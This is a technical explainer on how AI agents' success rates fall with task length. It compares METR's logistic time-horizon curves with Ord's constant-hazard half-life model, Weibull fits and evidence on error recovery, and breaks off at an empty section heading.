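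Then METR published its results for Opus 4.5, and the model's human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before, had a horizon of 440 minutes. The horizon for Opus 4.5 is so large because the formula divides by β − β_H, which is close to zero at the model's slope of about 0.58. The blogger cautioned against reading much into the number, since both curves predict almost no successes on tasks that long.

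The human-relative horizon depends far too much on the human success curve. METR has played down that curve because its contractors had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Taken at face value, the curve gives the contractors an 80% horizon of only 8 minutes. When the blogger tried a stronger human baseline, with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 fell from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

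The two six-hour agents show a further problem:

| Human baseline | Invented agent (β = 0.77) | Steeper agent (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's contractors (22% at 16 hours) | about 140 h | about 18 h |
| Stronger baseline (50% at 16 hours) | about 2 h 30 min | about 3 h 55 min |

Against METR's contractors, the invented agent's horizon is almost eight times as long as the steeper agent's, although the invented agent does worse on every task under six hours. Its lead comes from task lengths at which neither agent succeeds often, and 140 hours is far beyond METR's longest task. With the stronger baseline, the steeper agent has the longer horizon. Getting worse at easy tasks can also lengthen an agent's horizon on this measure, if it flattens the agent's curve. This is a concern for Opus 4.5, which the blogger notes was slightly less reliable than earlier models on short tasks.

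Comparing agents with people is still useful without a crossing point. The fitted curves put Opus 4.5 at 43% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks, compared with 30% and 22% for the contractors. So Opus 4.5 did better than METR's contractors across the lengths METR tested, though perhaps not better than professionals with a good reason to finish. The blogger agrees that settling the question requires better human data. Nguyen and Fithian plot every agent's success rate at fixed human completion times. Adding people to such a chart would show who is ahead at each length without extending either curve past the longest task.

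## The constant-hazard model and the half-life of an agent

METR's logistic curve describes how success rates fall with task length, but it doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offered an explanation and a simpler curve. He proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, however much of the task it has already done.

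The constant-hazard model comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate of failure per unit of time among those that have not yet failed. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard, so physicists can describe it by its half-life, the time in which half of a sample decays. Ord hypothesizes that each agent also has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon and is measured in the time a human would take to do the task rather than the agent's running time.

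Ord wanted to know why an agent that can do an 8-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two 8-hour tasks in a row. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, but only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

### From a chain of steps to a half-life

Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which takes a person s minutes. The agent must get every step right, and it fails each one with probability q, regardless of what came before. Its chance of completing the task is

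p = (1 − q)^n

The task's human time t is n × s, so the exponent n equals t/s. Let h be the human time at which p is one half, so that (1 − q)^(h/s) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/h gives

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a 1% risk of failure per step, the success rate drops below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard illustration. If each step takes a person a little over five minutes, 69 steps take six hours, which is the invented agent's 50% horizon.

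In this model, the way a task is divided into steps doesn't affect the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent is equally likely to get through an hour of work whether the hour is a single task, six tasks of ten minutes each, or one task of 20 minutes followed by 40 that take a minute each. The risk of failure also doesn't depend on how long the agent has already worked. An agent with a six-hour half-life that has worked for five hours without a fatal error still has a 50% chance of getting through the next six.

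### The fixed ratios between horizons

Since the curve has only one parameter, every horizon is a fixed multiple of the half-life. Solving the formula for t gives

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The table compares an agent that has a constant hazard and a half-life of 6 hours with the invented agent, whose logistic curve has the same 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Multiple of the half-life | Constant hazard | Invented agent (logistic) |
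|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 31 s | 3 s |
| 99% | 1/69 | 5 min | 1 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 55 min | 21 min |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1 h 56 min | 1 h |
| 50% | 1 | 6 h | 6 h |
| 20% | 2.3 | 14 h | 36 h |

With a constant hazard, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. The invented agent's is a sixth, so its hazard cannot be constant. It succeeds less often than the half-life curve predicts on short tasks and more often on long ones. On 24-hour tasks, the half-life curve predicts 6% success and the logistic curve predicts 25%.

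Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that passes 90% of one-hour tasks would pass 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the agent's half-life takes the square root of the success rate, so a 25% success rate would rise to 50%, then 71%, then 84% with successive doublings.

Ord used the ratios to estimate how long the horizons for higher success rates lag behind the 50% horizon. When horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given task length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. At the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, those lags shrink to about six months and just under two years.

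### How well the curve fits

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and compared them with the logistic curves by eye. The exponential fitted better for some agents and worse for others, and Ord judged it roughly as good overall. Because the exponential has one parameter and the logistic has two, Ord thought the exponential was the more likely description. Ord calls this evidence "merely suggestive" and asks for a formal statistical comparison.

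The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon provides a simple check on the constant-hazard model. Under the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference well within the noise.

That is fair for one agent, but the other agents deviate from the half-life curve in the same direction. Under the curve, the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of roughly five. Even the lowest ratio among the 12 OpenAI models in the previous section was 3.5. Failures on easy tasks inflate the ratio somewhat, but the shared-slope fit still puts it above five.

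The half-life curve fits a different set of problems better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested it in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. They took human time from the five fastest solvers of each problem. They tested 22 AI configurations, each a model at a given reasoning setting, sometimes with an agent's control loop. For each configuration, they sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential to the groups' average success rates. The median fit accounted for 92% of the variation between groups. Half-lives ranged from 7 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 4 hours for GPT-5.4.

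The fit uses only six points, and Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group in which the AI solved nothing, which removes some of the evidence about the hardest problems. The fit was also poor for a few configurations, with GPT-5.1 at only 47%. More importantly, Holmes and Schmitt doubt that Project Euler problems are long chains of steps. Most require finding one mathematical shortcut, after which little work remains. If an exponential fits these problems too, a good fit on other tasks is weak evidence that a chain of steps causes the decline.

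### The human results

The success rate of METR's human contractors fell more slowly than the half-life curve predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at 25% on 3-hour tasks, 12.5% on 6-hour tasks and about 6% on 12-hour tasks. Their success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes, which would point to an important weakness in current AI. But the human curve pools people of different ability, and this alone can produce a slow decline. If half the contractors had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half had a half-life of 12 hours, the whole group would succeed on 52% of 90-minute tasks and 25% of 12-hour tasks. These rates are close to what METR observed, even though each person in the example has a constant hazard. At 12 hours, nearly all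 the successes would come from the stronger group.

Each AI agent has its own curve, so differences in ability cannot distort it in this way. Ord noted in a footnote that differences between tasks can distort it if some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

METR records whether an attempt passed, but not when a failed attempt went wrong. Estimating a hazard from this data therefore requires treating a two-hour task as if it were the first two hours of a longer one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that this assumption can't be tested with METR's data, which never includes the same task at two lengths. Modelling a task as a chain of steps further assumes that every step is necessary, that the steps are independent and equally risky, and that the agent never recovers from an error.

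If a task fails only after a second failed step, the success rate stays close to 100% on short tasks, where two failures are unlikely, and then falls more steeply. The 80% horizon becomes about half of the 50% horizon. Real agents deviate from the half-life curve in the opposite direction, so tolerance for a single failure cannot be the main reason they don't fit it. If every step instead has a backup method that fails independently, the risk per step drops from q to q², and the curve stays exponential with a much longer half-life.

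Steps can also fail together. In the extreme case, an agent either understands the software and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, so task length has no effect on success. With weaker correlation between steps, success falls with task length, but more slowly than an exponential. It falls faster than an exponential if the hazard rises during the attempt.

There is evidence that errors cluster and that agents get worse as they go. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, 40% of steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3% of steps after a correct one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of the clustering may arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. And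 if one error already makes an attempt fail, later errors cannot lower the success rate further. Ord's curve depends on how the chance of the first fatal error changes, and neither paper's figures isolate that.

Success rates often still decline exponentially when some steps are riskier than others. For example, if a task repeatedly cycles through nine steps with a 0.1% risk of failure each and one step with a 10% risk, its success rate declines exponentially over many cycles, with a half-life of about 60 steps. If much of the risk instead comes from something every task requires once, such as understanding the instructions, the curve starts below 100% and falls more slowly.

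A blog post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, takes unequal steps to the other extreme and assumes that only the hardest one matters. It gives each task a number of random draws proportional to its length and each AI model a number that reflects its ability. The model succeeds if the highest draw is its own. The chance of this is the model's share of all the draws, which works out as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

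This is METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed at 1. It has one parameter, as Ord's curve does, so neither is simpler. The fitted slopes of 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, which the post attributes to errors in the human times. A slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which almost exactly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes.

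The post acknowledges that its focus on the hardest step leaves out failures on other steps, just as a constant hazard leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors. Ord replied that the constant hazard was a first approximation, meant as a null hypothesis, and that other accounts would probably beat it.

### When agents correct their own errors

Suppose an agent still makes an error on each step with probability q, but catches and repairs it with probability c before it does any damage. Only uncaught errors are fatal, so the risk per step is q(1 − c), and

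p = (1 − q(1 − c))^n

If the per-step error rate q is small, catching a fraction c of errors multiplies the hazard by almost exactly 1 − c and the half-life by almost exactly 1/(1 − c). With a 1% error rate, the half-life is 69 steps if the agent catches none of its errors, 138 if it catches half and 693 if it catches 90%. The success curve stays exponential in every case.

The calculation shows that an agent that repairs nine errors in ten has the same shape of curve as one that repairs none. This undercuts Ord's inference from the exponential shape that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. We also can't tell from the half-life alone whether an agent makes few errors or repairs many.

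Measuring c requires reading what the agents did. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, which would roughly double the half-life. On web tasks alone, they corrected 66 of 201 errors (33%), which would lengthen the half-life by about half.

Whole runs recover less often. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. The two results are compatible because a run with several errors has to recover from all of them. Duan and colleagues also counted local repairs, such as typing into the right box after first choosing the wrong one, which do not guarantee that the whole task succeeds.

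Errors may also linger before they do damage. Wang and colleagues model this with a chain of three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of making a contaminated run fail permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive.

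The simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. Recovery is five times as likely as permanent failure at each contaminated step, so c is five sixths, and the risk of a fatal error falls from 3% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, 61% of runs survive 100 steps. The results differ mainly at the start, where the hazard is lower because an error needs time to become fatal. The hazard then settles to a constant.

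The curve is no longer exponential if c depends on task length. Longer tasks may give an agent more chances to test its work, which would flatten the decline. They may also make an early mistake harder to find among hours of later work, which would steepen it.

### Why horizons grow exponentially

In a chain of steps, small improvements in reliability produce large gains in length. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate p as

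n = ln(p) / ln(1 − q) ≈ −ln(p) / q

Halving the error rate per step therefore doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, though the same gain would look tiny on an ordinary benchmark.

Fogelson and colleagues then link error rates to computing power. Error rates tend to fall as a power law in the computation used for training, so each doubling of computation cuts errors by a fixed percentage. Developers have increased that computation exponentially, so error rates fall exponentially over time and horizons grow exponentially. If horizons doubled every seven months, the error rate per step would halve every seven months. This explains why horizons grow exponentially, but not how quickly, which depends on how fast computation grows and how much each doubling reduces errors.

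*A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026, Effective Altruism Forum) gives the hazard a different meaning. It treats a long task as a collection of requirements and human time as a rough count of them. The hazard is the share of requirements in a field that the agent cannot yet meet, even after retrying and fixing its mistakes. If that share is 2%, the agent has about a 50% chance of being able to meet every requirement in a task that draws 34 at random.

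The average success rate declines exponentially, as in Ord's account, but for a different reason. An agent with a constant risk of random slips would pass the same task on some attempts and fail it on others, while an agent that lacks a particular skill would fail the tasks that need it every time. A curve of average success against task length cannot distinguish between the two.

Sourbut guessed, while acknowledging the uncertainty, that the hazard falls because developers train on exponentially growing amounts of relevant data. Sourbut also suggested that growth in horizons could slow quite soon, as developers run short of existing data and of room to expand computing power. But METR's November update showed horizons doubling about twice as fast as the original seven-month trend.

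### Why the 50% and 80% trends run parallel

Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. A constant hazard explains the match, because both horizons are then fixed multiples of the half-life. But the match isn't evidence that the hazard is constant, because the trends run parallel whenever progress stretches the success curve along the time axis, whatever the curve's shape. In the version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of the research group Forethought, Ord infers from the parallel trends that progress has been dividing the hazard by the same factor at every point. That follows if the hazard is constant, but not for every curve. With a logistic curve of slope 1, for example, halving the hazard at every point triples the 50% horizon but multiplies the 80% horizon by only 2.25.

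Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute started from the same puzzle. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, keeps the assumption that every step is necessary but drops independence. The chance of finishing a task is then the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that all the earlier ones went right. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

−ln p = the sum of −ln(chance of success) over all the steps

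Each term is the step's surprisal, which is zero for a step the agent is certain to get right and grows as success becomes less likely. Ududec assumes that the sum grows roughly as a power of task length, with separate adjustments for the AI model and the task. If the power is 1, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in Ord's model. If all AI models share the same power, a better model has a smaller hazard at every length, and its 50% and 80% horizons are longer than a weaker model's by the same factor.

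Ududec fitted this to METR's results and examined the remaining errors. Under METR's logistic fit, groups of AI models had done unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. The new fit removed this pattern, but a similar one among the tasks remained, and Ududec suspected that the fit still misrepresents something about them. The chain also doesn't explain why all AI models should share the same power.

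*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by one of the researchers behind METR's horizon paper, calls random failure at each step "definitely part of the explanation" but warns against assuming that the number of steps an agent takes is proportional to the time a human needs. Other possible explanations in the post include vaguer goals on long tasks and agents' poor management of time and computing resources.

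### Ord's change of mind

On 4 February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a model that allowed the hazard rate to vary and found that it fell with task length for every AI model. If the hazard rate does fall, agents would do better than the half-life curve predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Their 99% horizons would probably be less than a seventieth of their 50% horizons.

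Zhao has since shown that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard, provided the hazard differs from task to task. Most of METR's agents have such curves. Ord's revised view therefore holds for the average curve, but the hazard within a single task could still be constant.

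## Curves in which the hazard falls with length

The half-life curve has only one parameter, so it has no room for a hazard that changes with task length. The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, κ (kappa):

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

At t = h the exponent is −1 whatever the value of κ, so h is again the 50% horizon. The hazard at human time t is

ln 2 × (κ/h) × (t/h)^(κ−1)

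which is proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life curve. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls. With κ at 0.5, for example, the hazard at four hours is half the hazard at one hour.

Under a falling hazard, an agent still succeeds less often on longer tasks because it has to get through every minute, but its success rate drops more slowly than under a constant hazard. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate on the half-life curve and raises it to the power 2^κ on the Weibull curve. An agent that passes 80% of one-hour tasks would pass 64% of two-hour tasks if κ were 1, and 73% if κ were 0.5.

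Two horizons are enough to work out κ. At the 80% horizon, (t/h)^κ has to equal ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, which gives

κ = 1.13 / ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

The invented agent's horizons are 6 hours and 1 hour, so its κ is 1.13 / ln 6, or about 0.63. Each doubling of task length lowers its hazard by 22%.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton, whose results changed Ord's mind, started from Richard Peto's observation that large, long-lived animals don't get cancer in proportion to their size. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it does not have a thousand times the risk, probably because such animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wondered whether AI agents would need something similar to get through very long tasks. He also doubted that their hazard was constant, since hazards in medicine rarely are. People are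 most at risk in infancy, then fairly safe for decades, then at risk again in old age.

In January 2026 Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve and a logistic curve to METR's results for each of 14 AI models and for METR's human contractors. Hamilton compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and ran a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the parameters of all the AI models together, as a check. Hamilton estimated the uncertainty in κ with a bootstrap over individual runs, and a bootstrap over whole tasks gave similar results.

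κ was below 1 for every AI model and for the contractors. As Zhao summarizes the estimates, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard by 24%, and at 0.37 by 35%.

More capable AI models had much lower hazards overall, but Hamilton found no clear link between capability and κ, which determines how quickly the hazard falls. Hamilton took this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep a higher background rate of failure throughout. If so, developers might gain more from training models whose hazard falls as they work than from lowering the hazard everywhere.

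The fitted values of κ alone don't support that interpretation, because pooling contractors of different ability or tasks of different risk can also make the overall hazard fall.

Hamilton was cautious too, and recommended staying agnostic about long tasks after finding that the logistic curve fit about as well as the Weibull. In METR's data, tasks that take longer are also harder, so a curve plotted against human time partly reflects difficulty. The fit also has to estimate κ and the overall level of the hazard together from limited data, and errors in one can offset errors in the other. Weak models fail nearly everything beyond the shortest tasks, so their results give little information about the shape of the curve, and Hamilton regarded the GPT-2 result as probably meaningless.

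Errors in the human times are another reason to doubt the exact values of κ, since they flatten any success curve and so lower κ. Barry's March 2026 note for METR included a Weibull fit for Claude Opus 4.6, with and without a correction for these errors. The uncorrected fit gave 50% and 80% horizons of roughly 11 hours 10 minutes and 1 hour 8 minutes, which implies a κ of about 0.5. The correction changed the horizons to 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes, which raises the implied κ to about 0.66. The correction is very uncertain, but on these figures errors in the human times account for about a third of the gap between a κ of 0.5 and the κ of 1 that corresponds to a constant hazard.

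### Ord's reading and the puzzle of Opus 4.5

A two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as its one-parameter special case, so Ord did not regard the better fit as decisive. He found it more persuasive that κ was statistically significantly below 1 for every AI model. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would provide, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks. For instance, if METR's short tasks happen to include some unusually hard ones, the estimate of κ will be too low for every model.

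Ord estimated that κ is typically about 0.6 for AI models and changed little as they improved. If κ is the same for all models, each horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, as under a constant hazard, but the fractions are smaller. When κ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% on the half-life curve. The 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth on the half-life curve.

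For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means a lower success rate on tasks shorter than the horizon and a higher one on longer tasks. Suppose a person with a κ of 0.37 and an agent with a κ of 0.6 both have a 50% horizon of 6 hours. The agent would pass more of the one-hour tasks (79% to the person's 70%), but the person would pass more of the 60-hour tasks (20% to the agent's 6%). Because of this advantage on long tasks, Ord still sees an important gap between people and AI agents, even though some agents' 50% horizons now exceed those of METR's contractors.

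Claude Opus 4.5 seemed likely to be the first AI model with a human-like κ. In METR's figures, its 50% horizon is more than ten times its 80% horizon, which implies a κ of about 0.48, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5. Ord, who had seen Hamilton's early results, was confident that adding Opus 4.5 would show a lower κ.

When Hamilton reran the analysis in February, the κ of Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other AI models. Its scale parameter, λ, which is the task length at which success has fallen to 37%, had become human-like instead. Ord was puzzled, because a lower κ would have explained the gap between the two horizons perfectly. He suggested that there was too little data on any single model.

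Later results support that suggestion. Zhao refitted METR's older collection using only tasks with at least two runs and practically no penalty on the slope. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 132 minutes, less than half of METR's 4 hours 49 minutes, and the logistic slope was almost exactly 1. This implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes and a κ of about 0.8, so there is no unusual gap to explain. For GPT-5 the same procedure gave 121 minutes, not far from METR's 137. Removing the slope penalty shortened recent 50% horizons by no more than 20%, so the penalty cannot account for most of the change in Opus 4.5. The remaining difference presumably comes from which tasks and runs enter the fit.

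### The hazard in METR's logistic curve

METR's logistic formula is also a survival curve, which statisticians call the log-logistic. It starts at 100% for tasks of no length and falls toward zero, so it has a hazard at every length:

β × (1 − p(t)) / t

The hazard at a given task length is the slope times the failure rate at that length, divided by the length. The invented agent has a slope of 0.77 and fails 20% of one-hour tasks, so its hazard at one hour is 0.77 × 0.2 ÷ 1 hour, or about 0.15 per hour.

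On short tasks, the failure rate is close to (t/h)^β, so the hazard is roughly proportional to t^(β−1), as on a Weibull curve with κ = β. On very long tasks nearly every attempt fails, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the hazard approaches β/t. A task ten times as long then has a tenth of the hazard, compared with 43% on the invented agent's Weibull curve.

If β is 1 or less, the log-logistic hazard falls at every length. If β is above 1, the hazard rises until the odds of failure equal β − 1, then falls. For the steeper agent introduced earlier, with a 6-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2, the peak is at about an hour and a half. Zhao points out that β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

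METR's data give slopes both above and below 1. In Zhao's refit of the older task collection, 15 of 32 AI models had slopes above 1, including o3 at 1.07 and GPT-5 at 1.11. GPT-5's hazard would rise until tasks of about 17 minutes and fall after that. On the larger 2026 collection, GPT-5's slope was 0.79, and only one of 20 models had a slope above 1. So whether the hazard rises or falls on short tasks depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of curve.

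The logistic curve's hazard eventually falls with task length for any positive β, however the agents perform, so a good logistic fit in the middle of the range is not evidence that the hazard falls on long tasks. The Weibull curve's hazard can rise or fall, depending on the data, but the direction has to be the same at every length.

The real pattern may be less regular than either formula allows. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty levels off between 2 and 30 minutes. In survival terms, the hazard drops almost to zero and then rises again, which no single value of κ or β can produce. For the strongest AI models, though, Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve was nearly the same as the standard one.

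### The power-law tail

Far beyond the 50% horizon, the 1 in the logistic formula's denominator hardly matters, and the success rate is approximately

p(t) ≈ (t/h)^(−β)

Statisticians call this a power-law tail. As tasks get longer, each doubling of length multiplies the success rate by a factor that gradually approaches 2^(−β), which is about 0.58 for the invented agent. Going from 12 to 24 hours multiplies that agent's success rate by 0.69, and going from 60 to 120 hours multiplies it by 0.62.

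On the Weibull curve, each doubling of task length cuts the success rate by a larger proportion than the last. The invented agent's success rate is multiplied by 0.55 between 12 and 24 hours, by 0.40 between 24 and 48 hours, and by 0.24 between 48 and 96 hours. The half-life curve falls much faster.

The difference is clearest in the average length of work an agent would complete before its first fatal error, if a long task were a short one continued. With a 6-hour half-life, the average is 8.7 hours. On the Weibull curve it is about 15 hours. On the logistic curve it is infinite, as it is for any slope of 1 or less, because the success rate falls too slowly with task length for the average to be finite. Nobody should expect a real agent to behave that way, since the infinite average comes from extending a formula far past the lengths METR has tested.

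### Three curves for one agent

The table applies all three curves to the invented agent. The logistic and Weibull curves pass through both of the agent's horizons, 6 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80%. The exponential, or half-life, curve matches only the 50% horizon.

| Human time | Logistic (β = 0.77) | Weibull (κ = 0.63) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 minutes | 94% | 93% | 98% |
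| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 3 hours | 63% | 64% | 71% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 37% | 34% | 25% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 60 hours | 14% | 5% | 0.1% |
| **99% horizon** | 57 seconds | 27 seconds | about 5 minutes |

Between one and six hours, the logistic and Weibull curves are never more than about a percentage point apart, because they have to agree at both ends of that range and both fall smoothly in between. At 12 hours the gap is still only three points, and an evaluator would need a very large number of tasks of that length to detect it.

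By 60 hours, the logistic curve gives almost three times the success rate of the Weibull and about 150 times that of the exponential. On a task that takes a person a month of full-time work (160 hours), the logistic gives a success rate of 7%, the Weibull 0.4% and the exponential about one in 100 million. Someone who could easily check a solution might reasonably pay for repeated attempts at 7%, but not for a single attempt at one in 100 million.

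The pattern comes from how the hazards change with task length. On ten-minute tasks, the logistic and Weibull curves both have a hazard of about 0.27 per hour, more than twice the exponential's constant 0.12. At six hours, the logistic hazard is 0.06 and the Weibull hazard is 0.07. At 60 hours, they are 0.01 and 0.03, and small differences in hazard add up over tens of hours.

With the same numbers, the three curves also give different chances of finishing a task that is partly done. Suppose again that a long task is a short one continued, and that the invented agent has completed the first six hours of a 12-hour task without a fatal error. The exponential curve gives it a 50% chance of completing the rest, the Weibull 68% and the logistic 74%.

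All three figures at 60 hours are extrapolations, since the longest task in METR's 2026 collection took 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect newly built, longer tasks to continue the nearly straight relationship between log time and difficulty found so far. Difficulty could level off again for a while or rise more steeply. In either case, the success rate would differ from what all three curves predict.

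### Disagreement about the 99% horizon

For short tasks, the failure rate on the exponential curve is nearly proportional to length, so a task a tenth as long is about a tenth as likely to fail. On the invented agent's logistic curve, a task a tenth as long is about a sixth as likely to fail, and on its Weibull curve a little under a quarter as likely. For 1,000 one-minute tasks, the exponential curve predicts 2 failures, the logistic curve 10 and the Weibull curve 17.

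Hamilton preferred the Weibull partly because the logistic curve makes failures on easy tasks vanish too quickly, whereas real systems keep a background rate of random error. Failures vanish more slowly under the Weibull, but its failure rate also approaches zero as tasks get shorter. On one-second tasks, the invented agent would fail about once in 800 attempts. With the 99.5% ceiling that Barry tried, it would fail at least once in 200 attempts, however short the task.

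The published ratios make the effect of curve choice on high-reliability horizons look clearer than it is. Ord wrote that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Hamilton gave two ratios, a tenth and a hundredth, but attached both to a success rate of 99.9%, so one of the percentages must be a mistake. The difference is smaller for the invented agent, whose Weibull horizon is about half its log-logistic horizon at 99% (27 seconds against 57) and about a quarter at 99.9% (0.7 seconds against 2.9).

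The ratio depends on how closely the two curves agree at lower success rates. If they agree at both 50% and 80%, as in the table of three curves, they stay close until fairly high success rates. If they agree only at 50%, they can already be some distance apart at 80%, and the gap grows rapidly as the success rate approaches 100%. The next table keeps the invented agent's logistic curve fixed and matches the Weibull curve to it in different ways.

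| How the Weibull is matched | κ | Weibull 80% horizon | Weibull 99% horizon | Logistic ÷ Weibull at 99% | Logistic ÷ Weibull at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50% and 80% horizons | 0.63 | 60 min | 27 s | 2 | 4 |
| Same 50% horizon and same steepness there | 0.56 | 47 min | 11 s | 5 | 16 |
| Same 50% horizon, κ chosen to give Ord's ratio | 0.47 | 33 min | 3 s | 20 | about 130 |

Lowering κ from 0.63 to 0.47 makes the ratio at 99% ten times as large. κ could be off by that much, given both Hamilton's bootstrap and the changes between METR's task collections. Hamilton's hundredfold figure probably belongs to 99.9% and the tenfold figure to 99%, since the last row has a ratio of 20 at 99% and roughly 100 at 99.9%.

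For the ratios to be that large, the two curves must already differ at success rates well below 99%. In the last row, the 80% horizon is 33 minutes for the Weibull and an hour for the logistic. Hamilton described the two fits as giving nearly equal horizons between 20% and 80%. That is hard to reconcile with a twofold gap, although such a gap can look small on a chart that covers a hundredfold range.

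For at least one real agent, Opus 4.6, the logistic and Weibull curves in Barry's fits for METR differ much less than Ord's twentyfold figure would suggest. Before any correction for errors in the human times, their horizons were within about 7% of each other at both 50% and 80% success. Extending the curves gives 99% horizons of about 19 and 8 seconds respectively, a ratio of roughly two and a half, and the ratio rises to about five at 99.9%.

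Even a factor of two and a half is large for anyone who needs 99% reliability. Under the half-life curve, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about ten minutes. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance, but regards horizons at this reliability level as "deeply uncertain".

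## How differences between tasks of equal length shape the curve

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might pass each of them half the time, or pass half of them every time and never pass the others. According to METR, actual results fall between these two extremes. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

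If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only 3% of them. This actually happens on about two thirds of the tasks, so the 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks GPT-5 can do rather than luck on a given run.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of agent-task pairs, every run had the same result. They calculated that this would happen in only about 60% of pairs if each run were an independent draw at the success rate the fitted curve gives for that task's length. Even 60% is high because many pairs have an obvious outcome, such as a strong agent answering a ten-second question. The gap between 60% and 83% comes from differences that human completion time doesn't capture. Some tasks are harder for every agent than their length suggests, and some suit one agent better than another.

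Further runs of the same task therefore add little information, and retrying a failed task helps less than the average success rate suggests.

### How constant hazards combine into a falling one

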